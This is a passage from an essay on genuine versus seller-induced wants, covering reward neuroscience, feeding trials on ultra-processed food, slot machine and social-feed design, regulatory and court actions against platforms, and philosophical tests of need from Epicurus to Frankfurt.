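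If people have a similar signal, it will not protect them from sugar-sweetened soft drinks, because the tongue and the gut will both correctly detect the sugar. As far as these experiments show, the gut's signal registers that sugar has arrived, not whether the body was short of it. *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference* describes a comparable signal for fat, so a milkshake could trigger both signals.

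### Wanting and liking

Wanting sweet things and enjoying them usually go together, but they depend on separable processes in the brain. *Liking* is the pleasure of receiving a reward. *Wanting*, in the technical sense, is the pull towards a reward, which a cue can trigger and which may occur without conscious desire.

The distinction comes largely from the work of Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan. He and his colleague Terry Robinson review the evidence for it in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024). They recount that most researchers in the 1980s, including Berridge, believed the brain chemical dopamine produced pleasure. Berridge set out to measure the effect in rats by watching their faces, because human infants, apes and rats all lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. If dopamine caused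 the pleasure of sweetness, rats should lick their lips less when a drug blocks dopamine.

The drug made no difference. Berridge and his colleagues then used a neurotoxin to destroy almost all the relevant dopamine connections. Some rats lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the affected regions, and they never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord. Yet they still licked their lips as normal rats do when the researchers put a sweet solution into their mouths. After training that made the sweet taste repellent, the same rats gaped at it, which shows that their reactions were not fixed reflexes. When the researchers stimulated dopamine instead of removing it, rats pursued and ate more food but showed no more signs of enjoying it.

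Studies of people suggest the same. Drugs that suppress dopamine reduce how much people say they want a reward, but not how much they like it. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have too little dopamine, give normal ratings to sugar and to chocolate and vanilla milkshakes. Up to 45 per cent of Parkinson's patients prescribed drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors may develop strong new urges, sometimes including binge eating or compulsive shopping.

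In some experiments, animals want something they do not like. Researchers placed rats near a metal rod that gave a mildly painful shock. Rats normally touch such a rod once or twice and then keep away. But in some rats, the researchers used light to stimulate part of the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, whenever the rat encountered the rod. These rats hovered over the rod, touched it repeatedly, and climbed over a barrier to get back to it. The stimulation did not make the shocks pleasant. When the researchers instead paired the stimulation with either sugar or cocaine, rats pursued the one paired with it and ignored the other.

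The shock-rod result depended on amygdala stimulation, which is not part of ordinary eating, and Robinson and Berridge present it only as proof that wanting can become completely independent of liking. They think this may happen in a few extreme cases of human addiction. They argue that in most drug users who become addicted, wanting grows while liking stays roughly the same. In their theory, repeated, intermittent use makes a susceptible person's dopamine system over-responsive to cues, an effect that can last for years. They cite a ten-year study of drinkers in which those who developed an alcohol disorder came to want alcohol more, while their liking for it remained high and stable.

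Samuelson and Swinkels's model already gave reason to think that the strength of a drive does not measure a need. These experiments are evidence that it does not reliably measure pleasure either. A seller can therefore raise sales by adding cues that increase wanting, without making the product more enjoyable. The smell of cinnamon rolls probably works this way, since cues produce short bursts of wanting, and a bakery needs only a weak oven hood to let the smell spread.

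Cassidy and Tong describe how hunger normally makes the brain's reward system more sensitive, while signals of fullness, including leptin, a hormone released by fat tissue, make it less sensitive. They propose that very rewarding foods overwhelm this balance. Laboratory mice that eat plain chow all their lives keep a normal weight, but those that eat a diet high in both fat and carbohydrate become obese. This result doesn't establish whether anything similar happens to people who are free to stop eating.

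### The feeding trials

The best-known test is a trial that Kevin Hall and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health published in 2019. It compared ultra-processed and unprocessed food. The term *ultra-processed* comes from Nova, a system that classifies foods by how they are made. Ultra-processed foods, such as sweets, mass-produced bread and many breakfast cereals, are made industrially from extracted ingredients and additives.

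*Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis?* describes a trial in which ten men and ten women lived in a hospital ward for 28 days. They spent two weeks on each diet, in random order, and ate as much as they liked. Hall's team matched the food on offer for calories, overall energy density, fibre, sugars, sodium and the proportions of fat, protein and carbohydrate. The volunteers rated the two diets as equally pleasant and familiar.

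According to *Ultra-processed foods consumption and health-related outcomes*, the participants nevertheless ate 508 more kilocalories a day on the ultra-processed diet than on the other. The excess was all carbohydrate and fat, not protein. They gained 0.9 kilograms in two weeks on the ultra-processed diet and lost 0.9 kilograms on the other.

The equal ratings count against the idea that people eat more of such food because it tastes unnaturally good. *Ultra-Processing or Oral Processing?* notes that the trial did not confirm either of the early explanations, that the food is exceptionally palatable or that it is less filling. Ratings of pleasantness measure liking, so the volunteers may have wanted the ultra-processed food more without liking it more, but the ratings are no evidence for this. Eating speed is a simpler explanation. The volunteers ate the ultra-processed meals faster, taking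 in about 48 kilocalories a minute compared with 31.

Several trials have since tested eating speed directly. In *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*, Forde, Heuven and colleagues (2025) gave 41 Dutch adults two diets that were both about 95 per cent ultra-processed. One diet had foods with textures that people eat quickly, and the other had foods that take more chewing. The researchers matched the diets for palatability, portion size and energy density, and told people to eat until they were comfortably full. People ate 369 kilocalories a day less on the slow diet over two weeks. The gap did not shrink during that time, and differences in how much people liked the meals did not explain it.

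*The sustained effect of texture-based eating rate on food intake* (van Bruinessen, Heuven and colleagues, 2026), a smaller trial from the same group, found a weaker effect. Twenty adults spent 11 days on each diet, with only breakfast and dinner differing in texture. On the slow diet, they ate those meals about a third more slowly and consumed 6 per cent less food by weight, but their energy intake did not differ significantly. The two trials suggest that texture affects how much food people eat, and that its effect on calorie intake depends on what else they eat.

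Hall's trial also lasted only two weeks per diet. Rutigliani, Balagtas and Mattes (2026), in *A Critical Review of the Science on “Highly” Processed Food Intake*, report that daily intake on the ultra-processed diet fell by 25.5 kilocalories each day, while intake on the other diet showed no significant trend. If the gap between the diets averaged 508 kilocalories and shrank steadily at that rate, it was about 340 by the last day and would have reached zero about 13 days later. Rutigliani and colleagues conclude that the effect was probably transient. They may be right, but 14 days of data cannot show what would have happened afterwards, and the gap could equally have levelled off.

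The longest trial to provide all the food took place in people's own homes. Dicken, Jassil and colleagues (2025), in *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines*, recruited 55 adults in England who were overweight or obese and usually got at least half their energy from ultra-processed food. The researchers delivered a minimally processed diet for eight weeks and an ultra-processed one for another eight, in random order. Both diets followed the British government's healthy eating advice, and people could eat as much as they liked. They lost 2.06 per cent of their body weight on the minimally processed diet and 1.05 per cent on the ultra-processed one. The difference was statistically significant, with a plausible range of 0.14 to 1.87 percentage points.

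People also reported better control over their cravings on the minimally processed diet, and a larger drop in their craving for savoury food, but they rated its flavours lower and found it more trouble to prepare. Ten people left the trial while on that diet, two left in the break after it, and none left while on the ultra-processed diet. Rutigliani and colleagues add that the difference in weight loss appeared only in the first eight weeks, before people switched diets.

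This result rules out the simplest account, that ultra-processed food as such makes people eat without restraint. People who usually ate a lot of it ate less and lost weight when given ultra-processed food that met nutritional guidelines. In *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence*, Louie (2026) objects to commentary that called the smaller weight loss on this diet "excess consumption", since neither group gained weight on average. He also argues that none of the trials isolates processing as the cause. In a Japanese trial, nine men ate 813.5 kilocalories a day more on an ultra-processed diet, but that diet also contained about 15 grams less fibre. Nova's ultra-processed category includes sugary drinks, confectionery, fortified plant milks and wholegrain bread with emulsifiers, which have little in common nutritionally.

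Advice to eat less of these foods has been harder to test than the foods themselves. Rutigliani and colleagues summarise a nine-month Brazilian trial from 2026 with 167 children. Those whose families received more teaching sessions ate about one fewer ultra-processed item a day than the other children. Body mass index did not differ between the groups, but 44 per cent of participants had dropped out by the end.

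The feeding trials support the narrower claim that people eat substantially more of some diets than of others they find equally pleasant, and that texture is one reason. This shows that appetite responds to a product's design, but not that anyone chose the design to increase appetite. A manufacturer may make bread soft because soft bread keeps well or because customers buy more of it. If manufacturers keep the recipes that sell best, they can end up with food that people eat quickly without ever having considered eating speed.

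### Is it addiction?

In 2025 Darcey and colleagues tested the claim, common in popular accounts, that ultra-processed food "hijacks" the brain by flooding it with dopamine, as drugs do. They used the kind of brain scan used to measure dopamine responses to addictive drugs. Fifty healthy young adults of widely varying weights drank an ultra-processed milkshake high in fat and sugar, and on average they showed no significant dopamine response. Individuals varied a great deal, but heavier people did not respond more than lighter ones.

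The finding suggests that any dopamine release from a milkshake is typically much smaller than that from many addictive drugs, though the scans could miss a small one. The researchers measured responses after people drank, so the finding leaves open whether food cues provoke excessive wanting in some people. Robinson and Berridge cite brain-imaging evidence of strong responses to food cues in obese people who binge. They think such people may be unusually prone to such wanting, which would be hard to see in an average over 50 healthy adults.

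Those who believe in food addiction define it mainly by behaviour. The Yale Food Addiction Scale, a questionnaire, applies the standard criteria for drug disorders to highly processed food. A person qualifies if they have two or more symptoms, such as craving, loss of control or repeated failed attempts to cut down, and significant distress or impairment. Krupa and colleagues, who acknowledge that the diagnosis is controversial, report that 14 per cent of adults and 12 per cent of children meet this threshold, and that most of them do not have a recognised eating disorder. One difficulty is that dieters often fail to cut down, and the reason may be hunger. People need to keep eating some food, whereas drug users have no similar need to keep taking a drug.

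The animal evidence can also be read in more than one way. In the experiments that Krupa and colleagues describe, rats that were deprived of food for 12 hours a day and then given chow and sugar water for 12 hours began to binge on the sugar. After two weeks without sugar, they worked for 23 per cent more of it than before. Rats with sugar and chow available all day consumed a similar amount but did not binge. Since both groups had the same sugar, the schedule must have made the difference. This offers little reassurance to people who alternate between strict diets and lapses, but it counts against the view that sugar is addictive in any quantity or setting.

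In the most quoted experiment, Lenoir and colleagues let rats choose eight times a day between two levers. One delivered cocaine into a vein, and the other gave 20 seconds' access to water sweetened with saccharin, which has no calories. Of the rats offered both, 94 per cent preferred the saccharin. Raising the cocaine dose did not reverse the preference, nor did making the rats wait for the sweet water. Even rats that had been taking cocaine for six hours a day, and had greatly increased their intake, soon switched to saccharin. Rats also preferred sugar water to cocaine.

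The researchers concluded that intense sweetness may be more addictive than cocaine, but the rats' choices show only which reward they preferred under those conditions. Someone addicted to cigarettes might always choose an evening with their children over a cigarette, but that would not make time with their children more addictive. The experiment does show that rats can prefer sweetness to a powerful drug even when the sweetness, normally a cue for energy, provides none. The result could equally mean that cocaine is less compelling to most rats than its reputation suggests.

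### A natural limit

The amount people eat matters for an old test of whether a need is genuine. Epicurus, who taught in Athens around 300 BC, held that the wealth nature requires is limited and easy to obtain, while the wealth that empty opinions require has no limit. He divided desires into those that are natural and necessary, those that are natural but unnecessary, and those that are neither. Bread relieves the pain of hunger, and after that a richer dish can only vary the pleasure. A desire for fame or luxury has no point at which it is satisfied. By this test, a want reflects a genuine need if some amount satisfies it, and is induced if no amount does.

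The test has some appeal because thirsty people stop drinking once they have had enough, and people don't try to store up air. It also explains why a seller might prefer to sell things people want without limit, since satisfied customers stop buying.

If the limit is feeling full, however, the desire for ultra-processed food has one. Hall's volunteers ate too much, but they stopped at every meal. In the trial by van Bruinessen and colleagues, the most common reason people gave for stopping was "I was full" (60 per cent). One roll would probably satisfy the traveller's craving for a cinnamon roll. An induced want for food can be as easy to satisfy each time as the hunger it resembles, and the seller profits by inducing it again the next day.

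Robinson and Berridge mention people born without leptin, who crave food constantly even when they are obese, and whose brains respond strongly to the sight of food just after a meal. They feel no limit to their hunger because a genetic fault has removed a signal that other people have, not because anyone induced it. They still need food, so a test that classified their hunger as artificial because it never ends would be mistaken.

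The point at which people feel full also depends on what they are eating. In van Bruinessen and colleagues' trial, people gave almost the same ratings of fullness after the fast and slow meals, though they had eaten different weights of food. In Forde and colleagues' larger trial, the same people followed both diets and ate an average of 369 kilocalories a day more on the fast one. They kept up their usual exercise, so their energy needs should have been about the same on both diets. On at least one diet, then, their average intake must have differed from what they needed by about 185 kilocalories a day or more. People who stopped when they felt comfortably full were therefore not reliably stopping at what they needed.

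This calculation doesn't show which diet was wrong. The volunteers were mostly of healthy weight, and their weight did not change significantly on either diet, although they lost 0.43 kilograms of fat on the slow one. But the calculation does suggest a better use for Epicurus's idea. One can test whether a want's limit changes when the same person is given a different product, instead of asking whether the want has a limit. If the limit changes, something other than need is helping to set it.

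Epicurus might answer that the body sets the real limit, whatever anyone feels. In a saying attributed to him, he denies that the stomach is insatiable and blames the false opinion that it needs endless filling. McLeod's remark that a person who needs to eat also needs not to overeat puts the limit in the same place. A body can use only so much energy, and beyond that point more food does harm even if the eater still wants it.

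This limit does not curb craving. Eating an extra 500 kilocalories a day causes no pain at dinner and shows up on the scales only after a week or two, and any disease that follows may take decades. False beliefs are not the main problem either, since a traveller who knows exactly how many calories are in a cinnamon roll can still want one. The rats that kept returning to the shock rod presumably did not falsely believe it was good for them. Epicurus's remedy was to correct people's beliefs about what they need. That may help with luxury and fame, but the kind of wanting Berridge studies can persist when the beliefs are accurate.

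A further difficulty with locating the limit in bodily harm is that almost everything harms the body above some amount. Lenoir and colleagues had to keep their cocaine doses below the level that gives rats convulsions, and rats don't need cocaine. An upper limit therefore can't distinguish needs from other things. Unlike cocaine, food also has a lower limit, an amount below which anyone comes to harm, but appealing to that limit means returning to Wiggins's definition.

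## Slot machines, endless feeds and the appetite for novelty

Finding something out seldom satisfies curiosity for as long as a meal satisfies hunger. An animal that has just explored one part of its surroundings often goes straight on to the next. The makers of slot machines and social media feeds have built large businesses on this appetite for things that are new or uncertain.

### Why animals look for news

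In 1953 the psychologist Robert Butler shut rhesus monkeys in a box with two small doors of different colours. A monkey that pushed the correct door got a short look at the laboratory outside, and the monkeys learned to choose the right colour with no other reward.

Such knowledge is often useful later, for example in finding water when an animal gets thirsty. Samuelson and Swinkels argued that animals need a built-in liking for food because they cannot work out what eating does for them. It is even harder to work out how useful a fact will be before learning it, so the same reasoning suggests that animals need a built-in liking for information.

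In 2009, Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka found evidence of an appetite for information in monkeys. They let thirsty monkeys choose whether to see a symbol that showed, a few seconds early, whether a large or small drink was coming. The monkeys could do nothing with the information, but they came to choose it consistently. Some of the dopamine cells that responded to the prospect of water also responded to the prospect of learning how much was coming.

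Pigeons will even give up food for such signals. Jessica Stagner and Thomas Zentall (2010) offered pigeons two options. One gave food 20 per cent of the time and showed a colour that signalled for certain whether food was coming. The other gave food 50 per cent of the time, but its colours did not predict the outcome. The pigeons preferred the first. *Irrational choice and the value of information* (Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik, 2015), a study of similar choices in starlings, proposes that such signals are useful in the wild because a bird that learns no food is coming can leave and look elsewhere. The birds in the experiments could not do this, but they still chose the option with the informative colours.

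A *prediction error* is the gap between the reward an animal receives, *r*, and the reward it expected, *V*:

δ = *r* − *V*.

In a 1997 paper, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague linked dopamine to prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal expects and the reward it gets. A monkey's dopamine cells fire when juice arrives unexpectedly. Once a light reliably signals the juice, they fire at the light instead, and if the juice then fails to come, their activity dips when it was due. In the simplest models of learning, the animal corrects its expectation by a fraction of each error until the errors disappear and learning stops. John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall proposed in 1980 that animals also pay more attention to a cue when their recent predictions about it have been badly wrong in either direction. This makes sense if the animal can learn to predict better.

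### A fixed and a variable schedule

Suppose a fixed machine pays 10 coins on every tenth press of its button, while a variable machine gives every press a one-in-ten chance of paying 10 coins. Both pay an average of one coin a press.

A player who has learned the fixed machine's pattern expects nothing for nine presses and 10 coins on the tenth, and is right every time, so the prediction error is always zero. On the variable machine, the best the player can do is to expect one coin from every press. The error is then +9 on a win and −1 on any other press. These errors average zero, but their average size, ignoring the sign, is

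0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8 coins,

and it remains 1.8 however long the player continues. If Pearce and Hall are right, the player should gradually stop attending to the fixed machine but not to the variable one.

A win on the fixed machine is also a good time to stop, because the next nine presses pay nothing. On the variable machine, the press after a win is as likely to pay as any other. Charles Ferster and B. F. Skinner saw this difference in pigeons in the 1950s, when birds on a fixed schedule paused after each reward and birds on a variable one pecked steadily.

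If both machines stopped paying, the player of the fixed machine would know by the tenth press. The player of the variable machine could reasonably keep pressing for longer, because even a working machine gives 20 blanks in a row about 12 per cent of the time (0.9²⁰), and the figure falls below 5 per cent only after 29 blanks.

If each press now costs 1.1 coins, the player loses a tenth of a coin per press on average, but the prediction errors are the same as before, because the cost reduces what the player expects and what the player gets by the same amount. The size of the errors therefore doesn't show whether the machine is worth playing. In a forest, an animal's errors usually shrink as it learns where the fruit is. On the variable machine they never shrink, because each press is independent of the last. The player keeps being surprised, which once signalled that there was something to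 learn, even though the machine offers nothing to learn.

### Near misses and losses that look like wins

Slot machines pay out on variable schedules, and their designers have added refinements such as the virtual reel. The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll describes these inventions in *Addiction by Design* (2012), for which she spent years interviewing gamblers and people in the industry in Las Vegas.

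A mechanical reel with 22 stops and one jackpot symbol lands on that symbol once in 22 spins, so three such reels all land on it once in 10,648. In the 1980s, manufacturers began using a computer to pick each result from a longer list of numbers, each assigned to a stop on the visible reel. If the list has 64 numbers and only one is assigned to the jackpot symbol, all three reels land on it once in 262,144 spins, though they look the same as before. The designer can also assign extra numbers to the blanks just above and below the jackpot symbol. If each blank gets six numbers, the reel stops one place away from the jackpot symbol 12 times as often as it stops on it, compared with twice as often on an unweighted reel.

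At the end of the 1980s, Nevada's regulators banned programming slot machines to display a near miss after determining that the player had lost. They continued to allow virtual reels, which can produce a similar impression.

Luke Clark and colleagues (2009) tested the effect of near misses on 40 volunteers playing a simple two-reel game. The volunteers found near misses more unpleasant than clear misses, but near misses made them keener to continue, at least when they had picked the symbol themselves. This is another case in which wanting increased without liking. The evidence on whether near misses actually make people play longer is mixed. Kassinove and Schare (2001) found that students persisted longest after a game with near misses on 30 per cent of spins, compared with 15 or 45 per cent. Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2020) reviewed the research, ran their own experiments with pigeons and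 people, and found little support for the idea that near misses reinforce play.

Researchers have better evidence about losses that look like wins. A gambler who bets one cent on each of 20 lines on a video slot machine and wins 5 cents has lost 15 cents, but the machine still flashes and plays a winning tune. Mike Dixon and colleagues (2010) measured tiny changes in sweating while 40 novices played such a machine. The novices' bodies reacted to these losses much as they did to real wins, and more strongly than to ordinary losses. In a later study, Dixon's group kept the odds the same but replaced the winning tune with a negative sound, and most players then correctly remembered such spins as losses. Changing the cue in this way resembles adding white borders to a solar panel.

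Many of the regular players Schüll studied knew they would lose, so overestimating their chances does not explain why they played. A woman she calls Mollie said that she played "to stay in that machine zone where nothing else matters". Some players found a big win irritating because it interrupted them. Correcting such players' beliefs about the odds would probably not stop them wanting to play.

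### Feeds without an end

A newspaper has a last page, and early websites made readers click to see more. With *infinite scroll*, new items load before the reader reaches the bottom, and with *autoplay*, the next video starts unless the viewer stops it. Both remove a point where people would otherwise have to decide to continue. A recommender system then chooses what comes next, largely by predicting *engagement*. This means how much people use a product, measured by clicks, time spent or return visits.

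*Attention is all they need* (González de la Torre, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran, 2024) describes how companies improve these designs. A company tests two versions of a feature on large groups of users, keeps the one that produces more engagement, and repeats the process with the new data. This process optimises in the same sense as the selection that shaped the cuckoo chick's call, but it works in days instead of generations. Engineers do not need to know why one version produced more engagement, or whether users are glad of the extra time they spend.

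Endless feeds resemble slot machines less closely than popular accounts suggest. Viewers don't pay for each swipe, and a recommender is designed to show videos they will watch, whereas players must lose on most spins for a slot machine to make money. A feed also delivers real information, some of it useful. But in both cases, the next result takes almost no effort to reveal and might be much better than the last.

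González de la Torre and colleagues doubt the broader claim, made by some psychologists, that brains adapted to simple environments cannot cope with so much information. They point out that the internet holds no more information for someone who cannot use it than a jungle does for someone who cannot find their way around it. Information matters when it is relevant to a particular person, and the mismatch claim doesn't explain what makes it relevant. As with honey and cola, the bigger change may be how little effort it takes to get more.

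In *Fast-forward to boredom* (2024), the psychologists Tam and Inzlicht ran seven experiments with 1,223 participants to test whether swiping helps people find something interesting. In the first, 140 American adults spent ten minutes with a set of dull videos and ten with a set of interesting ones, in varying order, and could skip whenever they liked. They typically skipped 8 times in the dull set and 4 times in the interesting one. In the second, people predicted that being able to switch would make them less bored.

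The next three experiments found the opposite. In one, students either watched a single ten-minute video or spent ten minutes switching freely among several five-minute ones. In another, they watched a long video either with or without the ability to skip around in it. In the third, they watched videos they had chosen themselves on YouTube. Each time, students who switched were more bored, and they were generally less satisfied and less absorbed. Tam and Inzlicht suggest that switching breaks up attention, and that knowing about the alternatives makes the current video seem worse. According to the British Psychological Society, they compare watching without switching to visiting a cinema or theatre, where people expect a longer experience and so are more likely to pay attention.

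The sessions were short, and most of the videos lasted minutes, whereas a TikTok video may last only seconds and is chosen by a recommender based on the viewer's habits. The results were also less conclusive with online articles and with people outside universities. Still, the findings fit observations from ordinary life. In a study that Tam and Inzlicht cite, workers who recorded their boredom and phone use every hour were more likely to pick up their phones when bored, and they reported more boredom afterwards.

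Where the effect holds, bored people switch more, which makes them more bored. People who keep swiping may therefore look as if they have found what they wanted when they are still searching for it, and either case would count as a success if success were measured by engagement.

### Regulators and courts

The European Commission has objected to several of these features in a case against TikTok under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms. In February 2026 it issued a preliminary finding that TikTok's design breaks the law. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that the Commission is concerned that infinite scroll and a constant supply of new content could put users into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false". The Commission added preliminary findings on the protection of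 minors in July and on "rabbit holes" in November (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*).

In the November finding, announced in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the European Commission objects that the more someone interacts with videos about sadness or body image, the more of them the feed recommends. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) quotes an official who told journalists that the investigation was "addressing a business model". As of mid-November 2026 none of these findings was final. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine TikTok up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

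In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harm to a young woman, K.G.M., and awarded her $6 million. She said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. A judge refused to overturn the verdict, and ABC News reports in *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) that both companies have appealed. In August another American court ordered Meta to pay $567 million, mostly for treatment services for young people, according to the Associated Press's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026).

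Most of the other major cases have ended in settlements. In August Meta agreed to pay American states and territories up to $17.1 billion, about $5 billion of which depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar obligations (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). Meta admitted no wrongdoing. It must limit teenagers' use at night and let them choose a chronological feed, but a Stanford researcher noted that the agreement does not address infinite scroll.

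A second Los Angeles trial was due to open in November, but Snap, the last defendant, settled on 2 November. Bansal (2026) reports in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* that thousands of claims were still pending. Settlements set no precedent, and one law professor she interviewed thinks the companies have a decent defence because it is hard for plaintiffs to show that a specific feature harmed them. The cases so far are better evidence of what companies will pay to avoid a jury than of how infinite scroll affects people.

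### Wanting to have a want

The phrase "autopilot mode" suggests that users act without deciding to. Many people make the same complaint about themselves, and it is the basis of a second test for telling genuine wants from induced ones, under which a want is genuine if the person endorses it on reflection.

The idea draws on the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Frankfurt observed that people have desires about their own desires. He imagined a doctor who treats addicts and would like to understand them by feeling a craving for the drug, but does not want to act on it. Frankfurt thought it mattered more which desires people want to act on. An unwilling addict craves the drug but also wants to abstain, and wants to act on the desire to abstain. When he takes the drug anyway, he acts in a sense against his own will. A willing addict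 has the same craving and is happy to act on it.

Frankfurt was writing about free will and did not offer this test as a theory of needs. It cannot be one by itself, because a newborn needs milk but endorses nothing, and a hunger striker still needs food even though he rejects his desire to eat. The test is more plausible as a way to sort wants. It gives a reason to treat Mollie's wish to stay in the zone differently from Hayek's taste for Jane Austen, if Mollie would rather be rid of her wish and Hayek was glad of his taste. It also avoids Galbraith's mistake of condemning every want that other people helped create.

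In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song studied about 2,000 American smartphone users, concentrating on their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. For 20 days, they offered some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their daily use. These participants reduced their use by 56 minutes a day and continued to use the apps less after the payments stopped, which suggests that use is partly a habit. Other participants got an app that let them limit their own future use. They were not paid to set limits, but the limits reduced their use by 22 minutes a day, or about 16 per cent, over 12 weeks.

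People who would use an app exactly as much as they had planned to would have little reason to restrict themselves. The economists' model therefore includes a temptation that affects people at the moment of use but that they do not count when they plan ahead. In a simplified version without habits, suppose that the next minute on an app is worth *a* − *bx* to someone who has already spent *x* minutes on it. Planning ahead, that person would stop when this value reaches zero, at *x* = *a*/*b*. Temptation adds an amount γ to each minute, so the person actually stops at (*a* + γ)/*b*. The share of use due to temptation is

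γ / (*a* + γ).

In the full model, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for 31 per cent of use. This is nearly twice the effect of the limits, partly because people are not fully aware of their temptation and so do not guard against all of it. For someone who spends an hour a day on these apps, 31 per cent is about 19 minutes. The other 41 minutes would remain, so the estimate does not support the view that people would reject social media use in general if they thought about it.

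The estimate also relies on the assumption that the plan made in advance is the right standard. Someone may plan every January to spend the evenings reading Tolstoy, then watch videos instead and enjoy them. In the model, the extra videos count as a failure of self-control, but the plan may have been unrealistic.

### Can a seller shape reflection too?

People may endorse wants that someone trained them to have, which is an obvious problem for the test. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) examines how people adjust their preferences to what they can get, like the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. A person who has used a feed since childhood may sincerely think that an evening on it is well spent. Frankfurt's willing addict passes the test, since Frankfurt did not think it mattered how the addict came to accept his craving.

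Regret can be learned as well. In eighteenth-century Germany, critics warned that novels were spreading a "reading addiction" among the young, and some readers presumably felt guilty about a pleasure that few people would now condemn. Someone raised to believe that sexual desire is sinful may reject that desire on reflection for life, but it would be strange to conclude that the desire was not really theirs. People who say they are ashamed of their screen time may be reporting a real conflict, or they may have absorbed a common opinion about phones.

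Sellers can also appeal to reflective judgement. Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier's *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006) studied members of American health clubs who chose contracts costing over $70 a month. They went an average of 4.3 times a month, paying more than $17 a visit, when they could have bought a ten-visit pass at $10 a visit. Most of them probably wanted to be people who want to exercise, and clubs can make money from that second-order desire even if the member stays at home. A company that sold only what people endorse on reflection would still have a reason to influence their judgement.

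A defender of the test can reply that these examples show only that endorsement can be mistaken, and that people correct such mistakes by reflecting further. John Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, similarly asks whether a person would have resisted the development of a desire if they had paid attention to how it came about. A gym member who sees the attendance figures may cancel the contract, and a reader who learns why an earlier generation feared novels may stop feeling guilty. The traveller in the airport who finds out about the oven hoods may feel manipulated, or may be amused and buy the roll anyway. The defender can add that if people's considered judgement about their own wants has no authority, someone else will have to judge for them, and that person's opinions were also shaped by outside influences.

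This reply seems right about individual wants. If someone knows how a product works, has spent time away from it and still wishes they did not want it, that is good evidence against the want, and a regulator should take it seriously. The improved test is much less useful when an influence has shaped the standards people use to reflect. Someone whose upbringing taught them shame may learn exactly how this happened and still approve, because the shame now seems to them like insight. To say that they are wrong, the defender needs a reason to think the desire is good for them that does not depend on their endorsing it.

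## Likes, followers and the wish for approval

Harm could provide such a reason. Loneliness can damage people's health whether or not they approve of wanting company, so a test based on harm would not rely on standards that someone else had shaped. Company is also one of the more plausible human needs beyond survival. Social media platforms offer signs of company, such as likes and followers, in almost any quantity.

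### The need to belong

In *The Need to Belong*, the psychologists Baumeister and Leary (1995) make the standard case that belonging is a need. They argue that people have an innate drive to form and keep at least a minimum number of lasting, caring relationships. Satisfying it requires frequent, pleasant contact with a few people, within a stable bond of concern for each other's welfare. Friendly contact with a series of strangers is therefore not enough, nor is a bond with a devoted relative one never sees.

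Earlier writers, including Freud and Maslow, had made similar claims without testing them systematically. Baumeister and Leary set nine conditions for calling a motive fundamental. It should operate in almost any circumstances, affect people's emotions, direct their thinking, cause ill effects when thwarted, and prompt behaviour aimed at satisfying it. It should also exist in everyone, not derive from another motive, influence many kinds of behaviour, and help explain matters beyond psychology, such as patterns in history or economic life.

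They use the condition about ill effects to separate needs from wants. An unsatisfied want causes temporary distress, but an unsatisfied need leads to medical, psychological or behavioural disorder. They also expected that the drive would weaken once someone had enough relationships, and that a new friend or spouse could in time replace a lost one. They said that finding many people living happy, healthy lives in isolation would refute them.

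Their review found that people form bonds readily, resist breaking them, and tend to have worse health and adjustment when they lack them. Most of this evidence is correlational, and illness can also cause people to lose friends. In 2010 Julianne Holt-Lunstad and colleagues pooled 148 studies that followed people over time, and found that those with stronger social relationships had about 50 per cent higher odds of surviving. Researchers can't randomly assign people to years of loneliness, so some doubt about cause will remain. But the link is strong, and there is a good evolutionary reason to expect it. Groups share food and defend their members, and children who stay close to adults are more likely to survive.

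Leary also proposed that self-esteem is a gauge of how much other people accept and value us. When the reading falls, a person feels bad and tries to repair the relationship, much as hunger prompts someone to eat. *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* (Yong, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports that many schools and policymakers tried to raise self-esteem directly in the 1980s and 1990s, often with poor results. If Leary is right, they were trying to change the reading without changing the acceptance it measures. Such a gauge also has to rely on cues, because people can't directly observe how much others value them.

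### Belonging, approval and status

The wish for approval is close to the need to belong, but either can be satisfied without the other. A singer can have thousands of admirers and no close friends, and a family may take in a son even if it disapproves of almost everything he does. Still, Baumeister and Leary call approval a prerequisite for forming and keeping social bonds, which would explain why people care about it so much.

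Gabriel (2020), in *Reflections on the 25th Anniversary of Baumeister Learys Seminal Paper*, describes how researchers have since widened their account of the need from close relationships to social connections of all kinds. On the wider account, a like from a stranger might satisfy the need a little by itself, whereas on the original account it is at best a step towards a relationship.

Status is a person's rank relative to others, so one person can rise only if someone else falls. Everyone in a town could have more close friends than they have now, but they could not all have higher status. Approval falls between friendship and status, because everyone could receive more likes, but the likes become a ranking once people compare their totals.

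Yong and colleagues think people evolved to care about status because it brought influence, allies and mates. In their account, our ancestors lived in bands of roughly 100 to 150 people with fairly small differences in status, and someone who had lost standing could often regain it by being useful or generous. That may explain why people want status, but something can increase fitness without being a need, and a person can live well with middling status.

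### What a like count changes

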